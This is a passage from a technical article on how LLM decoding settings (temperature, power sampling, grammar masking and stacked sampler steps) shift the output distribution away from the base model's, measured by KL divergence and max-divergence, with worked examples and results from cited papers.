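where H is the entropy, the average of ln(1/q) over draws from q. Entropy can't exceed ln|V|, and ln Z isn't negative here, so KL(q‖p) is at most (T − 1) · ln|V|. With 50,000 tokens that is 2.2 nats per step at T = 1.2 and 10.8 at T = 2. For T below 1, the same algebra bounds KL(p‖q) by (1/T − 1) · ln|V|. This second bound goes to infinity as T goes to zero, as it has to, since greedy decoding drops every token but one.

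Tempering minimizes KL for a given entropy, much as renormalizing does for a given truncation. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) restates an older theorem: if one token is strictly more probable than every other, the distribution q with the smallest KL(q‖p) at a given entropy is p at some temperature. The paper illustrates this with the same three probabilities, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Reaching an entropy of 0.9 nats takes a temperature of about 2.7 and gives a KL of 0.34 nats, the minimum for that entropy.

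Small per-step values add up over a long response. If every one of 1,000 steps had the distribution (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), sampling at T = 0.5 would give a whole-response KL(q‖p) of 72 nats and a max-divergence of 95. At T = 0.9 they would be about 3.2 and 25. Near T = 1, the KL shrinks with the square of the distance from 1, while the max-divergence shrinks only in proportion to it, so a slight change in temperature produces a much smaller KL than max-divergence. These sums are for a sampler that applies the temperature at every step. If a training system samples at one temperature and computes its KL penalty at another, theRL penalty it computes matches neither these values nor zero.

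### Tempering tokens and tempering responses

"The model at temperature T" could also mean the distribution obtained by raising the probability of each whole response, rather than each next-token probability, to the power 1/T and renormalizing once over all responses. Decoding software uses the per-token version, which Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call "myopic" in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*.

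Suppose a model opens with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A there are two equally likely continuations, so each complete response beginning with A has probability 0.3. After B there is only one. At T = 0.5:

- Per-token tempering squares 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.36 and 0.16. B gets 0.16/0.52, or 0.31.
- Whole-response tempering squares 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16. B gets 0.16/0.34, or 0.47.

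The same nominal temperature lowers B's probability from 0.40 under per-token scaling and raises it under whole-response scaling. As T goes to zero, per-token sampling always starts with A and ends with a response whose original probability is 0.3, while whole-response sampling always produces B, the most likely response.

Per-token sharpening even makes this model's output more varied. The three responses have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the base distribution and 0.346, 0.346 and 0.308 after per-token sharpening, which is closer to uniform. The entropy rises from 1.089 to 1.097 nats although the temperature went down. Mattei and Loureiro found the same effect in a two-token model, which they say challenges the common belief that a higher temperature means more diverse text. They leave open how much this matters in real language models. The economy result holds at a single step, or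 for whole-response tempering over a finite set of responses, but a per-token tempered response distribution is generally not the closest to p among distributions with the same entropy.

What separates the two versions is where the renormalizing happens. For a response y with per-step normalizers Z_1, Z_2 and so on,

per-token: q(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · …)

whole-response: q(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Z

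The second Z is the same for all responses, while the product in the first depends on the prefixes that y passes through. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that the two coincide only if that product is the same for every response. In the example the product is 0.52 · 0.5 = 0.26 along either A branch and 0.52 along B, so per-token sampling favours each A response by a factor of two relative to B.

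Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, express the gap through what can follow each token. Write α for 1/T. Going from per-token to whole-response tempering multiplies the odds of token a against token b by

exp( (1 − α) · (H_α(a) − H_α(b)) )

where H_α(a) is the Rényi entropy, of order α, of everything that could come after a. (Rényi entropy is a family of measures of spread that includes the ordinary entropy at α = 1.) After A it is ln 2, after B it is zero, and α is 2, so the factor is exp(−ln 2) = ½. The odds of A against B fall from 2.25 to 1.125, as in the example. When α is above 1, whole-response tempering favours tokens that lead to a few likely endings over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. A sampler can't know which are which from the next-token probabilities alone, and this makes the whole-response version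 expensive.

### Local normalization distortion

Kempton and Burrell (2025) named the effect of the per-step normalizers "local normalization distortion" in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*. Truncation also causes it. In the example with A and B, the distortion is a factor of two, or 0.69 nats, in responses of only two tokens.

An earlier experiment suggests that the distortion may be useful. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) built global versions of top-k and top-p, which remove the same tokens as the usual local versions but renormalize only once, over whole strings. They prove that for some models the KL divergence between the local and global versions grows linearly with the maximum length, in both directions. They tested both on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters,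 at eight settings of each rule. Exact sampling from the global version is intractable, so they drew 500 local samples in turn, accepted or rejected each one according to how much local renormalization had distorted its probability, and kept the last one accepted. In most configurations the global text scored worse on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing. It was also shorter and more repetitive.

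The shorter length may account for part of the lower score. Both versions have already removed tokens, so neither is the model's real distribution. The difference between them matters for a divergence budget because it may be many nats, and software samples from the distorted one. The distortion is regular enough that *TempTest* uses it to detect machine-generated text without knowing which model wrote it.

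### When whole-response tempering doesn't exist

Per-token tempering produces a valid distribution at each step because Z is a sum over a finite vocabulary. Whole-response tempering sums over infinitely many finite responses, and this sum can diverge when T > 1.

Consider a model that stops with probability 0.01 at every step and otherwise emits one of four equally likely tokens, so each token has probability 0.2475. There are 4^n responses with n tokens before the stop, each of probability 0.01 · 0.2475^n. At T = 1.25 the exponent is 0.8, and the responses of length n contribute

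0.01^0.8 · ( 4 · 0.2475^0.8 )^n ≈ 0.025 · 1.309^n

to the normalizer. Each extra token makes the contribution 31% larger, so Z is infinite and there is no distribution to sample from or to measure a divergence against. This is a third way for a divergence to be undefined, besides empty grammar masks and generation that never ends. The base model here is perfectly ordinary, with an average response of about 100 tokens. Ordinary per-token sampling at T = 1.25 is fine as well, and in fact ends sooner, since the stop probability rises from 1% to 1.9%.

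Nor does it take a high temperature. In this family of models, with continuation probability c and k equally likely tokens, Z is finite only if

T < 1 + ln(1/c) / ln k

For c = 0.99 and k = 4 the limit is 1.007. Longer responses or more choices per step push it closer to 1.

A length limit makes Z finite again. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and cut-off responses counted as complete, whole-response tempering at 1.25 puts about 92% of its probability on responses that reach the limit, compared with 0.004% in the base distribution. The growth rate of such sums is called topological pressure in ergodic theory, from which Kempton and Burrell take their formal tools. Here it is ln 1.309, or 0.27 nats per token. None of this can happen below T = 1, where p(y)^(1/T) is never larger than p(y) and the sum can't exceed 1.

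### Sampling from the power distribution

Below T = 1, the whole-response version always exists, and researchers have tried hard to sample from it since late 2025. They call it the power distribution, written p^α with α = 1/T. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed sampling from it to make a base model reason better without further training. The motivation was a debate about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or mainly sharpens the distribution they already have. If it only sharpens, sampling directly from a sharpened distribution should work about as well as reinforcement learning.

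The sampler is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which starts from a draft and revises it at random so that the result approaches the target distribution. It extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens, up to 3,072, and attempts ten revisions after each extension. Each time, it picks a random earlier position, regenerates everything after it at a per-token temperature of 1/α, and accepts or rejects the new version. The acceptance probability involves p^α and the probability of generating each version from the other, but at this temperature the powers of p cancel, leaving the product of the new version's per-step normalizers divided by that of the old one. The procedure corrects exactly the distortion caused by local normalization, by favoring versions in which the model was confident at each step.

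Karan and Du used α = 4 (T = 0.25) and compared one response per problem on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, applied here with mathematics problems as training data.

| MATH500 accuracy | Base | Low temperature, per token | Power sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
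| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO on the two Qwen models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside GRPO's training domain, it beats GRPO with all three models. But ordinary per-token low temperature already accounts for more than 60% of the improvement over the base model in every row. The remaining 3 to 8 points require generating about 8.8 times as many tokens.

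Faster samplers followed. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) prove that the power distribution's next-token probabilities equal the low-temperature ones multiplied by a factor for each token, then renormalized. A token's factor is the sum of p^α over everything that could follow it. They estimate this factor by generating trial continuations, and report latency more than ten times lower than with Markov chain Monte Carlo. To keep the number of trials manageable, they consider only the top few tokens at each step. The exact power distribution has the same support as p, but this sampler doesn't, so KL(p‖q) is infinite again. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead advances a population of partial responses, copying promising ones and dropping others. It ran 7 to 40 times faster than the original method and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

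Replies later in 2026 were less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied Karan and Du's method to three other base models, using sampling at a temperature of 0.6 as the baseline instead of raw sampling. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.35 to 3.50 points. On the much harder AIME problems, the paper tested two models on two years of problems. Greedy decoding beat power sampling in three of these four cases and trailed by 0.4 points in the fourth, while reinforcement learning was 6 to 14 points ahead of power sampling in all four. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. That looks like a problem with the target, p^α, as much as with the sampler, since repetitive text is highly probable under most language models. However, a chain with only ten revisions per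 block may also be far from p^α.

It is also unclear whether the successful samplers reach p^α. *Power-SMC* is a sequential Monte Carlo method, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that a much simpler method reproduces most of the gains from this class by generating several partial responses and periodically keeping the most likely. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a sampler's output follows the power distribution, and a divergence computed for p^α may not describe the text the sampler generates.

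Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, raise two objections that would apply even to a perfect sampler. One concerns majority voting, where a system draws several responses and returns the most common answer. When they replaced base samples with power samples at α = 4 in eight-way votes, accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. The example with A and B shows how this can happen. Suppose both A responses reach the right answer and B is wrong. The base distribution gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, so a large vote nearly always returns it. At α = 4 the weights are 0.0081, 0.0081 and 0.0256, so the right answer's probability drops to 0.39 and a large vote nearly always returns the wrong answer.

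The other objection bears directly on divergence budgets. For α close to 1, Yang and colleagues show that

KL(p^α‖p) ≈ ½ · (α − 1)² · Var( ln p(y) )

with p^α normalized and the variance taken over base responses to the prompt. The same α therefore moves different prompts by different amounts. At α = 1.1, a prompt whose responses have log-probabilities with a standard deviation of 3 nats moves by about 0.045 nats, and one with a standard deviation of 10 nats by about 0.5. A fixed temperature is not a fixed budget. Someone who wants a budget of, say, 1 nat on every prompt has to choose the exponent prompt by prompt.

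Tomihari and Sato show that the power distribution is the exact optimum of a common training objective, expected reward minus a weight times KL(q‖p), when the reward is the base model's own log-probability of the response. The exponent α is 1 plus the inverse of the weight, so α = 4 corresponds to a weight of one third. So no other distribution with the same KL from p has a higher average log-probability under p. How useful this is depends on how well the model's probabilities track correctness, and the AIME results suggest that they may not track it very well on hard problems.

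## Grammar-constrained decoding: the cost of being valid

A format constraint, like a temperature, can act on tokens or on whole responses. A developer who needs valid JSON can delete invalid tokens and renormalize at every step, which gives the masked distribution. Or they can restrict the distribution over whole responses to the valid ones and renormalize once, which gives the grammar-conditional distribution. The two distributions assign different probabilities to the same valid responses, and the masked distribution can be much further from the base distribution p than the grammar-conditional one is.

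### How a parser masks tokens

A formal grammar is a finite set of rules that defines which strings are valid. Before each new token, an incremental parser uses the text so far to determine which tokens could still lead to a valid string, and the decoder sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. The softmax then gives those tokens zero probability and renormalizes the rest. If the output has to be a JSON object, for example, the first token must begin with an opening brace. The end-of-sequence token is allowed only when the text so far is a complete valid string.

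A model's tokens rarely line up with a grammar's symbols. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar for bit-vector expressions in which a model writes the operator "bvand" as several tokens. After "bv", the parser has not yet received a complete operator, so a second component, the lexer, records that only "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor" remain possible.

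Different grammars can define the same set of strings. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that such grammars produce identical masks, so rewriting a grammar into an equivalent one can change decoding speed but not the output distribution.

Standard masks delete a token only if no continuation of any length could make the output valid. A decoder can therefore keep opening new braces until it reaches its length limit and stop with an invalid fragment. Dang, Song and colleagues measured this in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), using JSON function calls with a 128-token limit. Samplers built on ordinary masks produced valid output about 95% of the time. A mask that also checked whether the output could still be completed within the limit raised this to 100%, and decoding was only about 10% slower than with no constraint.

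From here on, we assume that every allowed prefix can finish in time and that the mask acts on the full vocabulary, since a mask applied after top-k may leave no token.

### The smallest possible divergence

Let p(valid) be the total base probability of all valid responses. The grammar-conditional distribution gives every valid response y the probability

q_cond(y) = p(y) / p(valid)

and every invalid response zero. Rejection sampling draws from exactly this distribution: it samples from p, throws the response away if it is invalid, and tries again. This takes 1/p(valid) attempts on average.

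No distribution that produces only valid responses is closer to p. Let q be any such distribution. For every valid y, p(y) equals p(valid) · q_cond(y), so

ln( q(y)/p(y) ) = ln( q(y)/q_cond(y) ) − ln p(valid)

Averaging over responses drawn from q gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_cond) − ln p(valid)

This is the identity for single-step truncation, applied to whole responses. The smallest possible KL(q‖p) is therefore −ln p(valid), and only q_cond reaches it.

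Among distributions over valid responses, q_cond also uniquely minimizes the max-divergence. The max-divergence is never below the KL, so it is at least −ln p(valid) for every such q. q_cond attains this bound because its log-ratio is −ln p(valid) for every valid response. Any other q that attained it would need q(y) ≤ q_cond(y) for all y, which is impossible because both sum to 1.

If 90% of a model's raw responses are valid, enforcing the format produces a KL divergence from p, the model's original distribution, of at least 0.11 nats. If 0.4% are valid, the divergence is at least 5.5 nats (8 bits), so a limit of 5 nats rules out every decoder that always produces valid output. A developer can reduce the divergence by describing the format in the prompt, but this also changes p, so a failure rate measured with the old prompt no longer applies.

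As with truncation, KL(p‖q) and D∞(p‖q) are infinite, unless the base model never produces an invalid response.

### What masking costs

Let a_t be the valid mass at step t, meaning the total base probability of the tokens that the mask allows there. Masking divides by it at every step, so a valid response has probability

q_mask(y) = p(y) / (a_1 · a_2 · …)

and its log-ratio, as with truncation, is the sum of −ln a_t along its path. With top-p, the threshold guarantees a minimum kept mass at each step. A grammar guarantees nothing of the kind, because the model may have put nearly all its probability on tokens that the grammar forbids.

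*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small grammar that shows what can go wrong, and Özgü and colleagues use it with a uniform model. The model writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The grammar allows only 00000 and the sixteen strings that start with 1.

Conditioning gives each of the 17 valid strings probability 1/17. Masking allows both bits at the first step, since each can lead to a valid string, and 0 is sampled half the time. After a 0, the only valid string is 00000, so the mask forces four more zeros.

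| Distribution | Probability of 00000 | Each string starting with 1 | KL from p | Max-divergence from p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 1/32 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |
| Grammar-conditional | 1/17 | 1/17 | 0.91 bits | 0.91 bits |
| Masked | 1/2 | 1/32 | 2 bits | 4 bits |

Conditioning on the grammar gives a KL divergence of log₂(32/17), or about 0.91 bits (0.63 nats). Under masking, the valid mass is 1/2 at each of the four forced zeros, so each one adds 1 bit to the log ratio of masked to original probability. The log ratio for 00000 is therefore 4 bits (2.77 nats). Strings that start with 1 are never masked, so their log ratio is 0. Half of the masked samples are 00000, so the KL is 2 bits (1.39 nats). If 00000 were a harmful output, conditioning would raise its probability from 3% to 6%, and masking would raise it to 50%.

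The gap between masking and the minimum grows without limit as the strings get longer. With 101 bits instead of five, the minimum KL is just under 1 bit, while masking has a KL of 50 bits and a max-divergence of 100. Changing the model can also make the gap arbitrarily large, even if the grammar stays at five bits. Suppose that after an initial 0 the model writes another 0 with probability only 0.001 each time. At least half its raw responses are valid, so the minimum KL is at most 0.69 nats, but masking now has a KL of 13.8 nats and a max-divergence of 27.6. Therefore, no single constant can bound the KL of masking, or even its excess over the minimum, for every model and grammar.

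Park and colleagues observed the effect in Mixtral-8x7B. When prompted for a binary string ending in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time. When masking enforced this five-bit grammar, only 30% of its strings ended in 1.

Masking can also go wrong when no single choice looks like a trap. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, consider strings of 30 bits with at most 15 ones, generated by a model that picks 1 with probability 0.7. The masked sampler picks ones at that rate until it has used all 15, then writes only zeros. Sampling from the grammar-conditional distribution spreads the ones out, with a probability of 0.482 of picking 1 at the first step. About 1.7% of raw strings are valid, so any sampler that produces only valid strings has a KL divergence from the raw model of at least 4.1 nats. Each forced zero adds −ln 0.3, or 1.2 nats,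 to the log-ratio between the masked and raw probabilities, which gives masking a KL of about 10.3 nats and a max-divergence of 18.1. The total variation distance between the masked and grammar-conditional distributions is 0.909, out of a maximum of 1.

### Future validity, the missing correction

A mask records whether a token can lead to a valid response, but not how likely the model is to produce one after it. The future validity of a prefix x, written Φ(x), is the base model's probability that x will end in a valid response. For the empty prefix it equals p(valid). Bayes' rule gives the next-token probabilities of the grammar-conditional distribution:

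q_cond(v | x) = p(v | x) · Φ(xv) / Φ(x)

where xv is the prefix x followed by the token v. Probability theorists call this a Doob transform: it reweights each step of a random process by the chance of reaching some final event from there. In the five-bit example, Φ is 1/16 after a 0, 1 after a 1, and 17/32 at the start. The probability of starting with 0 is then ½ · (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17, as it should be. Masking replaces Φ(xv) with 1 for every allowed token and renormalizes.

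Alpay and Senturk prove, as do Nie and colleagues, that masking and conditioning agree at a prefix exactly when all allowed tokens have the same future validity. That shared value can be low. If the model satisfies a grammar only once in ten million attempts, the masked distribution may still be identical to the grammar-conditional one, although both are then at least 16 nats from p.

Nie and colleagues express the one-step gap directly in terms of Φ:

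KL(q_cond‖q_mask) = the average, over tokens v drawn from q_cond, of ln( Φ(xv) / Φ̄ )

where Φ̄ is the average future validity of a token drawn from the masked distribution. It follows from dividing the two formulas for the next-token probability, since p(v | x) cancels. In the five-bit example the value at the first step is 0.68 bits (0.47 nats), and later steps add nothing.

For the reverse direction, Alpay and Senturk prove that KL(q_mask‖q_cond) at one step is at most ln(Φ_max/Φ_min), where Φ_max and Φ_min are the highest and lowest future validity among the allowed tokens. In their example, the only valid strings are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4, then finishes validly with probability 0.1 after "a" and 0.01 after "b". Masking keeps "b" at 0.4, while conditioning lowers it to 0.0625. The bound is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats and the actual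 KL is 0.47. If some allowed token can't lead to a valid string, as with the endless braces, Φ_min is zero. The KL is then infinite, because the masked sampler can choose a token that the grammar-conditional distribution excludes.

Multiplying by Φ would fix this, but calculating Φ usually takes too much computation. Standard parsing methods can add up probabilities over a grammar's rules when each rule has a fixed probability. As Park and colleagues point out, a neural network's next-token probabilities depend on the entire prefix, so the sum can't be broken down by rule.

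Nie and colleagues prove that computing future validity, Φ, exactly is hard even without a neural network. Suppose a model picks each of s symbols with equal probability and the length is fixed at n. The future validity of a first symbol y is the number of valid strings of length n that start with y, divided by s^(n−1). Multiplying Φ by s^(n−1) and summing over every y therefore gives the total number of valid strings of length n. For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as JSON and most programming languages, counting those strings is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computing Φ exactly is therefore #P-hard in general, though good approximations, and exact answers on small grammars, may still be possible.

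Approximations of Φ have to be very accurate when validity is low. Nie and colleagues show that if every estimate is within δ of the true Φ, the total variation distance from the correct next-token distribution is at most δ/(Φ̄ − δ). An error of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.11 when Φ̄ is 0.5. If Φ̄ is one in ten million, the error must be smaller than Φ̄ itself for the bound to be informative.

### How large the gap is in practice

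Nie and colleagues studied speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them so that the output follows the large model's distribution exactly. When a grammar mask is added, the procedure reproduces the masked distribution rather than the grammar-conditional distribution. Across 33 combinations of model and grammar, the samples were within 0.007 of the masked distribution in total variation.

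The main test grammar allows 988 strings of balanced brackets (a Dyck language), each at most three levels deep and at most 16 symbols long. The total variation distance between the masked and grammar-conditional distributions was 0.996 with Qwen3-8B as the base model and 0.418 with a toy model small enough for exact calculation.

Both cases used the same grammar, but the base models gave valid strings very different probabilities. Qwen3-8B produced a valid string with probability of about 10⁻⁷, so any always-valid decoder is at least about 16 nats (23 bits) from p, even before any optimization. A max-divergence of 16 nats is enough to let a one-in-ten-million failure become nearly certain. The toy model's future validity averaged about 0.47. The 0.418 figure is specific to one setting of the toy model's parameters, and the average over ten random settings was 0.319.

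A later run with Qwen3-8B gave a total variation distance of 0.999948. The model's p(valid) was about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, so −log p(valid) was about 18 nats. More than 99.99999% of the grammar-conditional distribution fell on the empty string, which counts as a valid set of balanced brackets. Masking returned the empty string only about once in 20,000 samples. The distribution with the smallest possible divergence from p therefore almost always outputs nothing, and a user who wanted brackets would prefer the masked one. When a model is this unlikely to produce the format, the grammar-conditional distribution mostly reflects the most probable way to satisfy the grammar.

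The JSON results are more relevant to ordinary use. Nie and colleagues defined five formats with few enough valid strings that they could calculate both distributions exactly for Qwen3-8B.

| Format | Valid strings | Total variation | Example of the change under masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | 3 | 0.188 | "error" rises from 8% to 27% |
| Type and value | 4 | 0.421 | type "b" rises from 1.7% to 43.8% |
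| Action and target | 18 | 0.174 | probability moves between field values |
| Method and path | 24 | 0.681 | the most likely path changes |
| Flag and code | 2,000 | 0.244 | one flag-and-code pair rises from 1.0% to 12.1% |

A system that reads the status field would receive about three times as many errors as implied by the model's probabilities. The gap also depends on the wording of the prompt, but it never fell below 0.119 with three wordings on the four smaller formats. These formats have no free-text fields, unlike most real JSON, so they don't show how large the gap is in a typical application.

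Exact future validity removed the gap in all five formats. The OneStep approximation was less reliable. It adds up the probability of the tokens that would be valid at the next position, but uses the current position's probabilities to avoid running the network again. On the toy model's brackets, it reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.359. On four of the JSON formats, tested with another small model, it almost eliminated the gap in one and widened it in the other three, in one case from 0.843 to 0.880. Estimating Φ from eight trial continuations per candidate token reduced the distance on brackets to 0.018, but took about 86 extra runs of the network per position.

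### Learning from earlier samples

Rejection sampling needs no estimate of Φ, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with the minimum KL divergence in nats. At a validity of 10⁻⁷, it needs ten million attempts per sample. Park and colleagues proposed adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), which starts as masking and improves as it draws more samples.

ASAp starts by estimating the future validity of every allowed prefix as 1. After each sample, it works backwards along the path and replaces each prefix's estimate with the average of the estimates for its possible next tokens, weighted by their base probabilities and with masked tokens counted as zero. In the five-bit example, one draw of 00000 lowers the estimate for the prefix 0 from 1 to 1/16, so the next sample starts with 0 with the correct probability of 1/17. A draw that starts with 1 leaves the estimates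 unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows.

ASAp can converge very slowly on realistic grammars. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 tasks in string manipulation, bit-vector logic and sentence parsing. On one string task, ASAp returned a correct program 1,588 times and masking 12 times. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363 times, because masking's bias favoured the most likely answer. Across the string tasks both could solve, ASAp gave correct programs 73% less often, although its expected values were closer to the target than masking's.

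*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it has to run into each error before it can exclude it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length. When errors are common and varied, ASAp does little better than rejection sampling. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also learns from failures by removing whole families of invalid continuations, but it rejects invalid attempts instead of masking tokens to force a valid output. Every sample it returns therefore comes from the exact grammar-conditional distribution. In a small test by Özgü and colleagues, it rejected 44–62% of its attempts.

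### Correcting masked samples with Monte Carlo methods

A sampler can also start from masked samples and correct them using only known quantities. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) does this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which the power samplers also use for whole-response tempering. Here, masking is used to generate the first draft and every revision. The unknown p(valid) cancels when the method compares the new version with the old one.

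In the simplest variant, Restart, each proposal is a new masked sample. The acceptance probability is the new sample's product of valid masses, a_1 · a_2 · …, divided by the current sample's, capped at 1. In the five-bit example this product is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for any string that starts with 1. The chain therefore always accepts a move away from 00000 and accepts a move to it with probability 1/16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.5 to 0.27 after one step and to 0.059, almost exactly 1/17, after ten.

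Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues repeated Park's tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. After ten steps, the KL from the target, estimated from 100 runs per task, was 2.1 to 5.1 times smaller than with masking. The size of the reduction depended on how the chain chose the position to regenerate from, and Restart did best. The true target is unknown, so they measured KL from p on the observed samples, which differs from KL(q‖q_cond) by the same constant for every sampler.

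They also generated test files for the SQLite database. Only 2 of 500 raw samples were valid, so any method that produces only valid files must have a KL of at least about 5.5 nats from the model's distribution. With 100 samples, ASAp had a larger KL from the target than masking did. They then used each method's files as starting points for a fuzzer, a program that searches for bugs by mutating inputs and running them. After an hour, the fuzzer had reached 33.7% of the database's code branches with files from the best Markov chain variant, 29.9% with ASAp and 28.3% with masking. ASAp therefore did better than masking despite its larger KL, and the Markov chain variants with a larger KL also reached slightly more branches than the others. Being closer to the model's own distribution helped overall, but it didn't predict which files would reach the most branches.

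Sequential Monte Carlo, the method behind *Power-SMC*, makes the correction on a population of partial responses, called particles. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to constrained generation, and *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) used masked decoding to propose each new token. With masked proposals and no other scoring, a particle's weight at each step is the valid mass a_t. The algorithm resamples particles in proportion to their weights, so those for which the mask removed a lot of probability tend to disappear. In the five-bit example, a particle that starts with 0 has its weight halved at each of the next four steps. The result converges to the grammar-conditional distribution as the number of particles grows, but a small population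 may lose every good particle early.

Dang and colleagues improve the proposals. In their probabilistic version, they train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of sequence model, to imitate the language model. They can easily compute a prefix's future validity under this simpler model, and they use it to steer the choice of tokens. They tested this version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 questions that ask for SQL database queries.

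| Correct SQL queries | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary masks | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Masks that check the remaining length | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With one particle, resampling can't correct the simple model's errors, and accuracy falls below that of ordinary masking. With eight particles, accuracy is 1.9 points higher than with ordinary masking, a gain of about ten questions, and nearly all of it comes from checking the remaining length. On the function-calling task, generation with the hidden Markov model was 3 to 10 times slower per token than unconstrained generation, depending on the size of the simple model.

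*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) reduces the computation needed to enforce the constraint. Its sampler checks far fewer tokens than a full mask does, and computes weights that correct the bias. The number of checks grows with the KL divergence between the unconstrained and constrained distributions, so sampling is faster for models that already tend to follow the format.

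In *GrammarRL* (2026), a sequential Monte Carlo sampler with ten particles scored 0.236 on the Gloss task, compared with 0.339 for greedy decoding. The sampler also reweighted every prefix by its apparent faithfulness to the source text, so it didn't target the plain grammar-conditional distribution. The low score may come from those extra weights as much as from the sampling.

### A correction learned in advance

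Özgü and colleagues propose SHIM, which trains a small classifier for each grammar before deployment to estimate future validity. They draw 1,000 unconstrained responses per grammar from the model and label each one as valid or invalid. The classifier learns to predict this label at every position from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. During generation, the decoder adds the logarithm of the classifier's estimate to the logit of each allowed token, so the output stays valid and the language model runs no extra steps.

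Özgü and colleagues tested the method with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 14 bit-vector grammars, measuring KL(q_cond‖q) for each sampler's distribution q.

| Sampler | Mean KL from the target to the sampler | Grammars where it did worse than masking | Seconds per sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | 0.165 | – | 2.97 |
| ASAp, up to 100 samples | 0.351 | 11 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3 | 3.64 |
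| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 7 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression was even faster than masking, probably because it steered the model away from branches that force long completions. ASAp did poorly partly because it was limited to 100 samples, whereas Park and colleagues used 2,000. Raising the limit would have taken a long time, since a single ASAp sample took about 84 minutes on one full SQL grammar. SHIM was less consistent on SQL. Only one of the four database questions required combining tables, and on that question masking was closest to the target, with a KL of 0.251 against 0.375 for the logistic regression.

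This experiment uses the KL direction that favours masking. Masking never lowers a valid response's probability below its base value, so KL(q_cond‖q_mask) can't exceed −ln p(valid), however large KL(q_mask‖q_cond) is. The experiment also compares the distributions only on valid responses that appeared in 1,000 raw samples. It would probably miss a response that the model almost never generates but that masking forces half the time, and such responses make masking's max-divergence large.

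SHIM also depends on the model producing some valid responses unaided. On the SQLite task, where 0.4% of responses are valid, 1,000 training samples would contain about four valid ones. On the bracket task, where the rate is 10⁻⁷, they would almost certainly contain none, and the classifier would have no valid examples to learn from.

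## Stacked settings, reported probabilities and numerical infinities

Users often combine a grammar mask with a temperature, one or more truncation rules and a penalty on repeated words. The engine, the software that runs the model and samples from it, applies these settings in sequence, each to the result of the one before, so the decoded distribution q depends on their order as well as on the settings themselves. Engines also differ in which step's probabilities they report, so a divergence computed from a log can be wrong even when every number in the log is accurate.

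### From raw logits to a drawn token

The documentation of vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, lists all its sampling steps in order. If the user requests log-probabilities, the engine by default computes them first, from the unmodified logits. It then sets the logits of all tokens outside an allowed list to minus infinity, removes banned words, blocks the end token if the response is still too short, adds any per-token biases and applies the penalties. Finally, it divides the logits by the temperature, applies min-p, top-k and top-p, and draws a token.

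Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, with base probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. This example follows D, the least likely token. The allowed list excludes B. A presence penalty subtracts 0.5 from A's logit because the response already contains A. The temperature is 2.

| After this step | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
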